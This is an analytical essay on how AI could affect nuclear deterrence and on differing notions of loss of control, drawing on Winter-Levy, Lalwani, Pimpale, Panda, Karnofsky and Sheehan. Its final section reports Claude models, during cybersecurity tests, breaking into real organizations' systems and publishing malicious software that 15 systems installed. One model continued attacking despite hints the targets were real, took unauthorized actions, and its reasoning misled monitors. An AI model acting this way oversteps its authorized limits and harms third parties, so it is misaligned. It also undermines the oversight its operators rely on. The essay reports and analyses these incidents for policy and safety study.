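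Supporters of damage limitation reply that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. They also argue that the ability to limit damage makes American threats more believable, even if nobody uses it. If they are right, AI would matter well before it made a perfect strike possible, because each improvement in tracking could save cities or strengthen a threat.

The two camps also disagree about whether technology inherently favors the side trying to find weapons over the side hiding them. According to the *2021 Nuclear Security Grant Proposal Example*, a research proposal published by the Stanton Foundation, one camp thinks it does, while the other thinks sensible investment can protect even small arsenals. The proposal suggests that this partly explains why they disagree about whether the United States should try to limit damage at all.

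Winter-Levy says that how much damage to accept is a political question rather than a technological one. He doesn't answer it, which leaves a gap in the argument. He and Lalwani give good reasons to think that AI won't make a first strike safe for the attacker, but a president who believed in damage limitation might not need it to be safe, especially if nuclear war already seemed likely. Acton's damage-limitation window describes the pressure such a president could feel.

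Lalwani doubts that a president would trust an AI system that claimed to have located every Chinese weapon, because nobody could test the attack in advance. Winter-Levy adds that the United States did not use its early nuclear monopoly to attack the Soviet Union. That single case can't show what another government would do. He also cites the American defeats in Vietnam and Afghanistan as evidence that superior technology doesn't guarantee political control. Those wars are a poor guide here because neither opponent had a nuclear arsenal to lose.

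### Why protecting an arsenal can be dangerous

Winter-Levy and Lalwani still see danger in AI, because many of the changes governments make to protect their forces make war or accidents more likely. A state that fears AI tracking may build more warheads and put more of them on trucks. Its rival may then build more warheads too. Trucks that drive faster to avoid detection have more accidents.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani also worry about changes to command arrangements. If a government fears that an enemy will intercept its messages or cut its communications, it may let launcher crews fire on their own authority or reduce the number of steps needed to retaliate. Either change makes the force harder to disarm, but also makes it easier for a mistaken crew to start a nuclear war. They think these dangers are greatest for states with fewer resources and less experience of managing nuclear weapons,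 such as India and Pakistan.

Deterrence could therefore survive while crisis stability got worse, even if AI never worked as well as its promoters claim.

### Whether states would adapt in time

The weakest premise in their case is that threatened states will adapt quickly enough. Winter-Levy describes a race between how fast AI progress turns into military advantage and how fast rivals respond. If rivals respond too slowly, a "window of vulnerability" opens. A fast takeoff, in which AI goes from below human ability to far above it within weeks or months, could open one suddenly, but slow bureaucracies could open one even without it.

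He also concedes that if the United States used better AI to analyze images and signals it already collects, China or Russia might not know that new countermeasures were needed, because nothing visible would change.

They reply that the attacker faces delays as well, because it would have to test the technology, rewrite its plans and persuade its leaders to take an enormous gamble. This supports their case less than it seems to, because the defender has a bureaucracy too. Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, offers further support by arguing that AI may improve military deception, acting as a "fog of war machine," according to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*. Geist also thinks that some of the search problems may be too hard for any computer, though Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far.

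Pimpale, an AI policy researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) that disarming a rival has always been too expensive rather than physically impossible. By the mid-2030s, AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold. The leading country could then afford satellites that scan the oceans with radar and lasers, drones that follow submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, which might reduce deaths from a first strike from millions to tens of thousands and make leaders more willing to order one.

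Pimpale's central idea is the cost-exchange ratio, or how much one side must spend to offset each dollar the other spends on weapons. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, the defender must spend ten times as much as the attacker. If AI lowers the interceptor's price to $100,000 and the missile's price stays the same, the defender needs to spend only a tenth as much as the attacker.

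But the example depends on a hundredfold fall in price. A tenfold fall would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, which only makes the two sides equal, before the rival adds any cheap decoys. Pimpale's evidence doesn't clearly support even a tenfold fall. At the space-launch companies Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, the direct cost of what they sell makes up 31 to 51 percent of spending. If AI eliminated all the rest, which is research and administration, total costs would fall by a factor of only two or three. Any further fall would have to come from cheaper production. Pimpale thinks this is possible, citing a satellite navigation device that can sell for over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand.

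The argument also assumes that the rival can't use AI to cut its own costs. This is more plausible for Russia than for China, which has a strong AI industry; Pimpale estimates that the United States leads China by about seven months. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay that argues more strongly than Winter-Levy and Lalwani do that AI will transform warfare, concludes that the United States probably couldn't disarm China. It also concludes that nuclear weapons would only give Russia more time, because Russia has almost no ability to compete in AI.

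Pimpale's argument is stronger for peacetime. MacDonald's countermeasures protect launchers on the roads, but Russia and China normally keep theirs in known garrisons, and most submarines are in port. A surprise attack would therefore have to find only a few submarines at sea, and missiles fired from near the coast could hit inland targets in under 10 minutes, before leaders had time to respond. The defender could prevent this by keeping more launchers and submarines on patrol, but that would bring back the risks of accident and hasty launch.

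Pimpale estimates that a country would need two to five years to build all this once it had a large enough lead in AI. That gives a rival time to respond, and Pimpale accepts that defenders can build tunnels and decoys relatively quickly. But the leader's better AI might then help it defeat those countermeasures faster than the rival could replace them.

The outcome depends heavily on which preparations the rival can see. Better analysis of existing intelligence could stay secret and might greatly improve a strike on mobile launchers. But Pimpale says the plan is viable only with missile defense, because some weapons would almost certainly survive the strike. The longer version of the argument calls for about 100,000 interceptors in space. An attacker might disguise their purpose but could hardly hide launching them. Secret progress in AI is therefore more likely to enable a strike that limits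 damage than one that prevents retaliation, unless a fast takeoff yields a method nobody has foreseen.

Pimpale agrees with Winter-Levy and Lalwani that governments may react long before anyone can carry out a disarming strike, by expanding their arsenals and allowing less time for decisions. Pimpale also considers treaties and sabotage of the leading country's AI projects, but warns that this country would have little reason to sign a treaty and that attacks on data centers could start a war. Winter-Levy and Lalwani recommend steps that make sense however fast AI advances. They want governments to bring AI and nuclear experts together, check nuclear networks for weaknesses that AI could exploit, and avoid describing AI as a wonder weapon that one country must get first.

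## How the two groups treat existential and loss-of-control risk

AI and nuclear experts who follow that advice will find that they mean different things by "losing control." Nuclear strategists mean that leaders can no longer keep a war from growing, even if every weapon and computer is doing exactly what its operators want. AI safety experts mean that operators have lost control of the AI itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) describes this as a model departing so far from its authorized limits that a human operator can no longer prevent or contain the harm.

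Nuclear escalation and loss of control over AI can each happen without the other. In the example of the warning satellites, the war turns nuclear because people misread one another, so a more obedient AI would not prevent it. An AI that attacked banks against its operators' wishes could do great harm without nuclear weapons. The two could also happen together, for instance if an AI in a warning system exceeded its limits during a crisis.

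Neither has to be an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic harm to humanity's future. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, sorts cases by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). So someone can take loss of control seriously without expecting extinction.

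### Panda's lessons from the nuclear age

Panda discussed AI and human survival in a short essay for a roundtable in Washington on February 10, 2026. The Federation of American Scientists held the roundtable with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI and helped fund the event. The essay appears in the federation's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026).

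Panda writes that AI, possibly including superintelligence, "may end up having catastrophic or existential consequences for humanity." His next sentence begins "If one believes in this premise," but he never says whether he believes it or how likely he thinks it is. He therefore advises people who already worry about AI, without arguing that they are right. Karnofsky, by contrast, put roughly even odds on things going well even if humanity remains reckless, in July 2025, after leaving Carnegie, according to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer*.

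Much of Panda's advice is about where the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons fails. People often compare compute, the processing power that AI needs, to the fissile material in a bomb. Only two isotopes suit the core of a nuclear weapon, and physics largely determines how much of each is worth worrying about. Inspectors can therefore count a country's material and check that none has gone missing. Nobody can similarly calculate how much compute makes an AI dangerous, because data, training methods and design also matter. Another difference is that private companies make and distribute compute, while states have always monopolized the material in weapons programs.

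Limiting a state's computing power might not stop it from building a dangerous AI in the way that denying it fissile material stops it from building a bomb. Matt Sheehan observes in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026) that Chinese researchers have been very inventive with far less computing power than their American rivals. A limit might still slow the largest projects.

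Panda also suggests that AI may never have a "Hiroshima moment." The world learned that the atomic bomb existed when the United States destroyed a city and then announced how. But when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, American aircraft detected radioactive particles, and analysts disagreed about whether they came from a weapon. Long afterward, President Truman still seems to have doubted that the Soviet Union had the bomb. News of an AI breakthrough might spread slowly too.

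AI may also improve step by step, with no single breakthrough to detect, and spread through armies and economies as electricity and aviation did. Gradual change would give governments more time than a hidden breakthrough, which could catch them unprepared, but it might never produce an event shocking enough to make them act.

For his next lesson, Panda argues that misperception, poor communication, bad incentives and badly functioning organizations, along with the bomb itself, caused the most dangerous moments of the nuclear age, such as the Cuban Missile Crisis. By analogy, he says, alignment, the technical work of making an AI act as people intend, won't be enough if the organization using the AI rushes it into service or cuts corners on testing. Panda also wants militaries to vet the people who operate powerful AI, as the United States vets those who work with nuclear weapons. One of his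 reasons is that some people have changed their behavior after interacting with AI systems.

Finally, he considers whether AI could have its own version of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and agree to inspections. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear-armed states promise to work toward disarmament. Panda thinks a similar exchange would be hard to arrange among the countries with the most advanced AI, those close behind and the rest. Although a government can supply a power reactor without supplying a bomb, a single AI model may be able to do both medical and weapons research, a further difficulty that Panda doesn't mention.

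Participants in the roundtable were also skeptical that governments could copy the nuclear regime. Several thought small agreements, voluntary commitments and regular expert meetings were more plausible places to start.

### Karnofsky's tripwires

If AI has no Hiroshima moment, governments need some other way to decide when to act. Karnofsky, who worked on this problem at Carnegie, argued in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years* (2025) that AI no longer had stable, well-understood limits. In early 2023, for example, an economics professor bet that no AI would reliably earn an A on his exam before 2029, then conceded three months later. Karnofsky concluded that automated cyberattacks, the spread of expertise in chemical and biological weapons, and sudden shifts in research and employment could become serious soon, although nobody could yet observe them. Governments that waited to understand such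 risks fully might act too late.

In the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), he had already proposed a way to prepare. A company or regulator could commit in advance that if a model gains a certain dangerous ability, the developer will delay it until certain protections are in place. For example, if an AI could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, its developer would have to prevent users from getting this advice and terrorists from stealing the model. If the developer couldn't do both, it shouldn't release the model or even store it.

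People can accept the same commitment even if they disagree about how soon such an AI will arrive. Those who expect it soon get protections soon, and those who think it will never arrive expect to pay for little more than testing.

In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) suggested six abilities that could trigger these protections. Two involve chemical and biological weapons, two involve cyberattacks, one involves political persuasion, and one is automating or greatly accelerating AI research. He looked for threats with a real chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion. Human extinction would cause far more damage than that, so a government could adopt his tripwires without accepting that AI poses an existential risk.

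In this paper, Karnofsky treated loss of control mainly as something developers must guard against. One of the difficult protections he listed was "assurance against rogue AI," a strong plan to prevent, detect or counter an AI that seeks power against its makers' wishes. He wrote that the science was young and that nobody knew when it would become reliable.

The main weaknesses of if-then commitments are that someone has to identify the dangerous ability in advance and that the tests have to detect it. Karnofsky acknowledged that a model might seem to lack an ability only because the testers had prompted it badly, so he wanted experienced researchers to try to get its best performance. Most existing tests were also much easier than anything an AI would have to do to cause a catastrophe, so he proposed "limit evals," the hardest tests that anyone could run in principle, such as asking an AI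 to guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a biological weapon. A developer also has to keep its promise when delay becomes expensive, but his paper on tripwires does not address enforcement.

Karnofsky's warning about speed has held up well. In May 2026, Singer reported in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that leading models had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades. This closely resembles one of the two cyber tripwires Karnofsky had published less than a year and a half earlier.

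### Loss of control in the work on China

Sheehan had written about catastrophic AI risk before, but his subject was how people in China viewed it. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, Sheehan (2024) noted that experts disagreed about whether AI could threaten humanity and declined to judge who was right. He traced the concern in China to scientists such as Wen Gao, the director of a major AI laboratory. In 2021 Gao co-wrote a paper warning that an AI able to improve itself repeatedly would bring catastrophe unless people took countermeasures. By July 2024 the Communist Party's leaders were calling for a system to oversee AI safety.

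Sheehan was careful in interpreting what those leaders meant, partly because the Chinese word *anquan* can mean "safety" or "security." "Human control" is ambiguous too. In 2023 Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control, while his 2024 agreement with Biden concerned human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

By July 2026 Sheehan was himself writing that even the world's leading AI scientists didn't know how to keep the technology safe as it grew more powerful. He proposed "AI safety in parallel," in which the United States and China each reduce risks for their own reasons and share some of their methods. The shared methods could include tests for whether a model can "intentionally evade the control of a human operator," which is loss of control in the AI-safety sense.

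Some safety methods also make a model more capable, so sharing them helps a rival. Sheehan would probably accept sharing a technique that made models 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable. His 2024 article describes a similar Cold War precedent, in which the United States shared with the Soviet Union technology for preventing accidental nuclear detonations. He conceded in 2026 that his approach might not be enough.

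In an article published two months before Sheehan's, Singer also calls for US-China talks on "extreme risks," but he concentrates on people misusing AI, for example to attack American banks. He wants the two countries to compare how they organize "red teams," groups that try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the problem. Such teams could also look for a model's attempts to evade control, although Singer doesn't discuss that use.

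Both men reject a deal that would relax US limits on chip exports in return for Chinese promises on safety. Singer adds that a grand bargain to end the wider AI competition is neither realistic nor desirable. A chips-for-safety deal would resemble the part of the NPT that rewards restraint with access to technology, so their opposition suggests one reason the bargain Panda considers would be hard to reach.

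Singer has also worked on AI safety with researchers outside Carnegie. He co-wrote Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), a paper on technical safety cooperation between rival countries, with the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and many others. Carnegie also lists Singer and Munga as contributors to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Singer and Munga 2026), a large international review of research on AI's capabilities and risks. These collaborations show that Singer's interests go beyond misuse, but the papers have so many authors that they are weak evidence of how likely he thinks loss of control is.

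### Different fears and different evidence

The nuclear scholars and the AI governance scholars differ in what they fear most and in what they would do about it.

| | Nuclear scholars | AI governance scholars |
|---|---|---|
| **Feared event** | A crisis or conventional war turns nuclear | People use AI to cause mass harm, or AI evades its operators' control |
| **Cause** | Leaders misread an attack or fear losing their weapons | AI's abilities grow faster than the protections against them |
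| **Evidence** | Past crises, war plans and the known effects of nuclear weapons | Tests of AI models and the speed of past progress |
| **Remedy** | Sturdier command systems, more careful war plans, talks between rivals | Tests tied to commitments, stronger safeguards, shared safety methods |

The evidence on both nuclear and AI risk is incomplete. What nuclear weapons do to a city is well known, but how a conventional war would become a nuclear one remains uncertain. Researchers can test an AI model directly, but they can't observe the worst outcome that a much more powerful one might cause. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that governments know what nuclear war looks like but have little idea what it would be like to live in a world where a rival had won the race to advanced AI.

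Acton's work on entanglement is about how conventional weapons threaten nuclear forces. It doesn't discuss AI that escapes its operators' control, but that doesn't mean he dismisses the danger. Similarly, Singer's article on US-China talks doesn't discuss nuclear war, which doesn't mean he thinks nuclear war is unlikely.

Limited expertise may explain some of these gaps. Winter-Levy said in the same interview that AI experts understand the emerging technology but not nuclear deterrence, while nuclear experts aren't necessarily keeping up with advances in AI. Panda may have left his premise open for this reason, although he doesn't say so.

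Speakers at the roundtable described much the same "translation problem." Policymakers often don't understand AI models well enough to write precise rules for them, and AI developers often don't know enough about nuclear operations to predict how their systems would behave in a crisis. The Federation of American Scientists suggested regular meetings between the two communities, joint exercises to find weaknesses, and a system for reporting incidents.

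### When AI models broke into real systems

A series of incidents at Anthropic, where Karnofsky now works, can be used to test Panda's claim that organizations matter as well as alignment. Neither Panda nor Anthropic has made this connection.

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations during cybersecurity tests. The models were told to find a hidden piece of information in a simulated network and that they had no internet access. They did have access, because Anthropic and the outside partner that had built the tests had misunderstood each other. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that checking every connection beforehand and monitoring the tests as they ran would have helped reveal the problem sooner. It judged the incidents to be closer to an operational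 failure than an alignment failure.

By September Anthropic had found a fourth incident and changed its mind about the cause. It concluded that the models had been too ready to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet, and reckless in pursuing their task. One model, Claude Mythos 5, published malicious software on a public site used by programmers, and 15 real systems installed it. When researchers reran parts of the test with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise.

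The incidents support Panda's claim about organizations. Anthropic believes none of them would have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as intended. Poor communication, which Panda lists among the causes of past nuclear crises, helped create the problem. The company also misjudged the incidents at first because it wanted to disclose them quickly and relied too heavily on the beliefs expressed in the models' output.

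But the comparison with nuclear weapons is limited, because the warheads in Cuba in 1962 could do nothing until people decided to use them, whereas Mythos 5 chose steps that nobody at Anthropic had planned. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorized actions in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, whose testers had deliberately given it internet access. A misconfiguration therefore can't explain what the model did in that test, which makes its behavior harder to discount.

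The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* puts more blame on the setup, because the same partner had built all four of Anthropic's tests. The setup explains how the models reached the internet, but not why they behaved differently once there. An unreleased research model ended its attack after recognizing that its target was real, although reruns suggested this was partly luck. When Anthropic later simulated a similar situation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models.

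These incidents fall well short of the loss of control that AI safety researchers fear most. Anthropic, assessing its own models, found no sign that they had hidden their actions, worked together or pursued goals beyond their assigned task. METR, an independent AI evaluation group, has agreed to investigate. Anthropic could presumably have stopped each test if it had known what was happening, but it didn't discover the earliest break-in, from January 2026, until August. Some of the new monitoring tools it tried afterward would still have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the internet as simulated.
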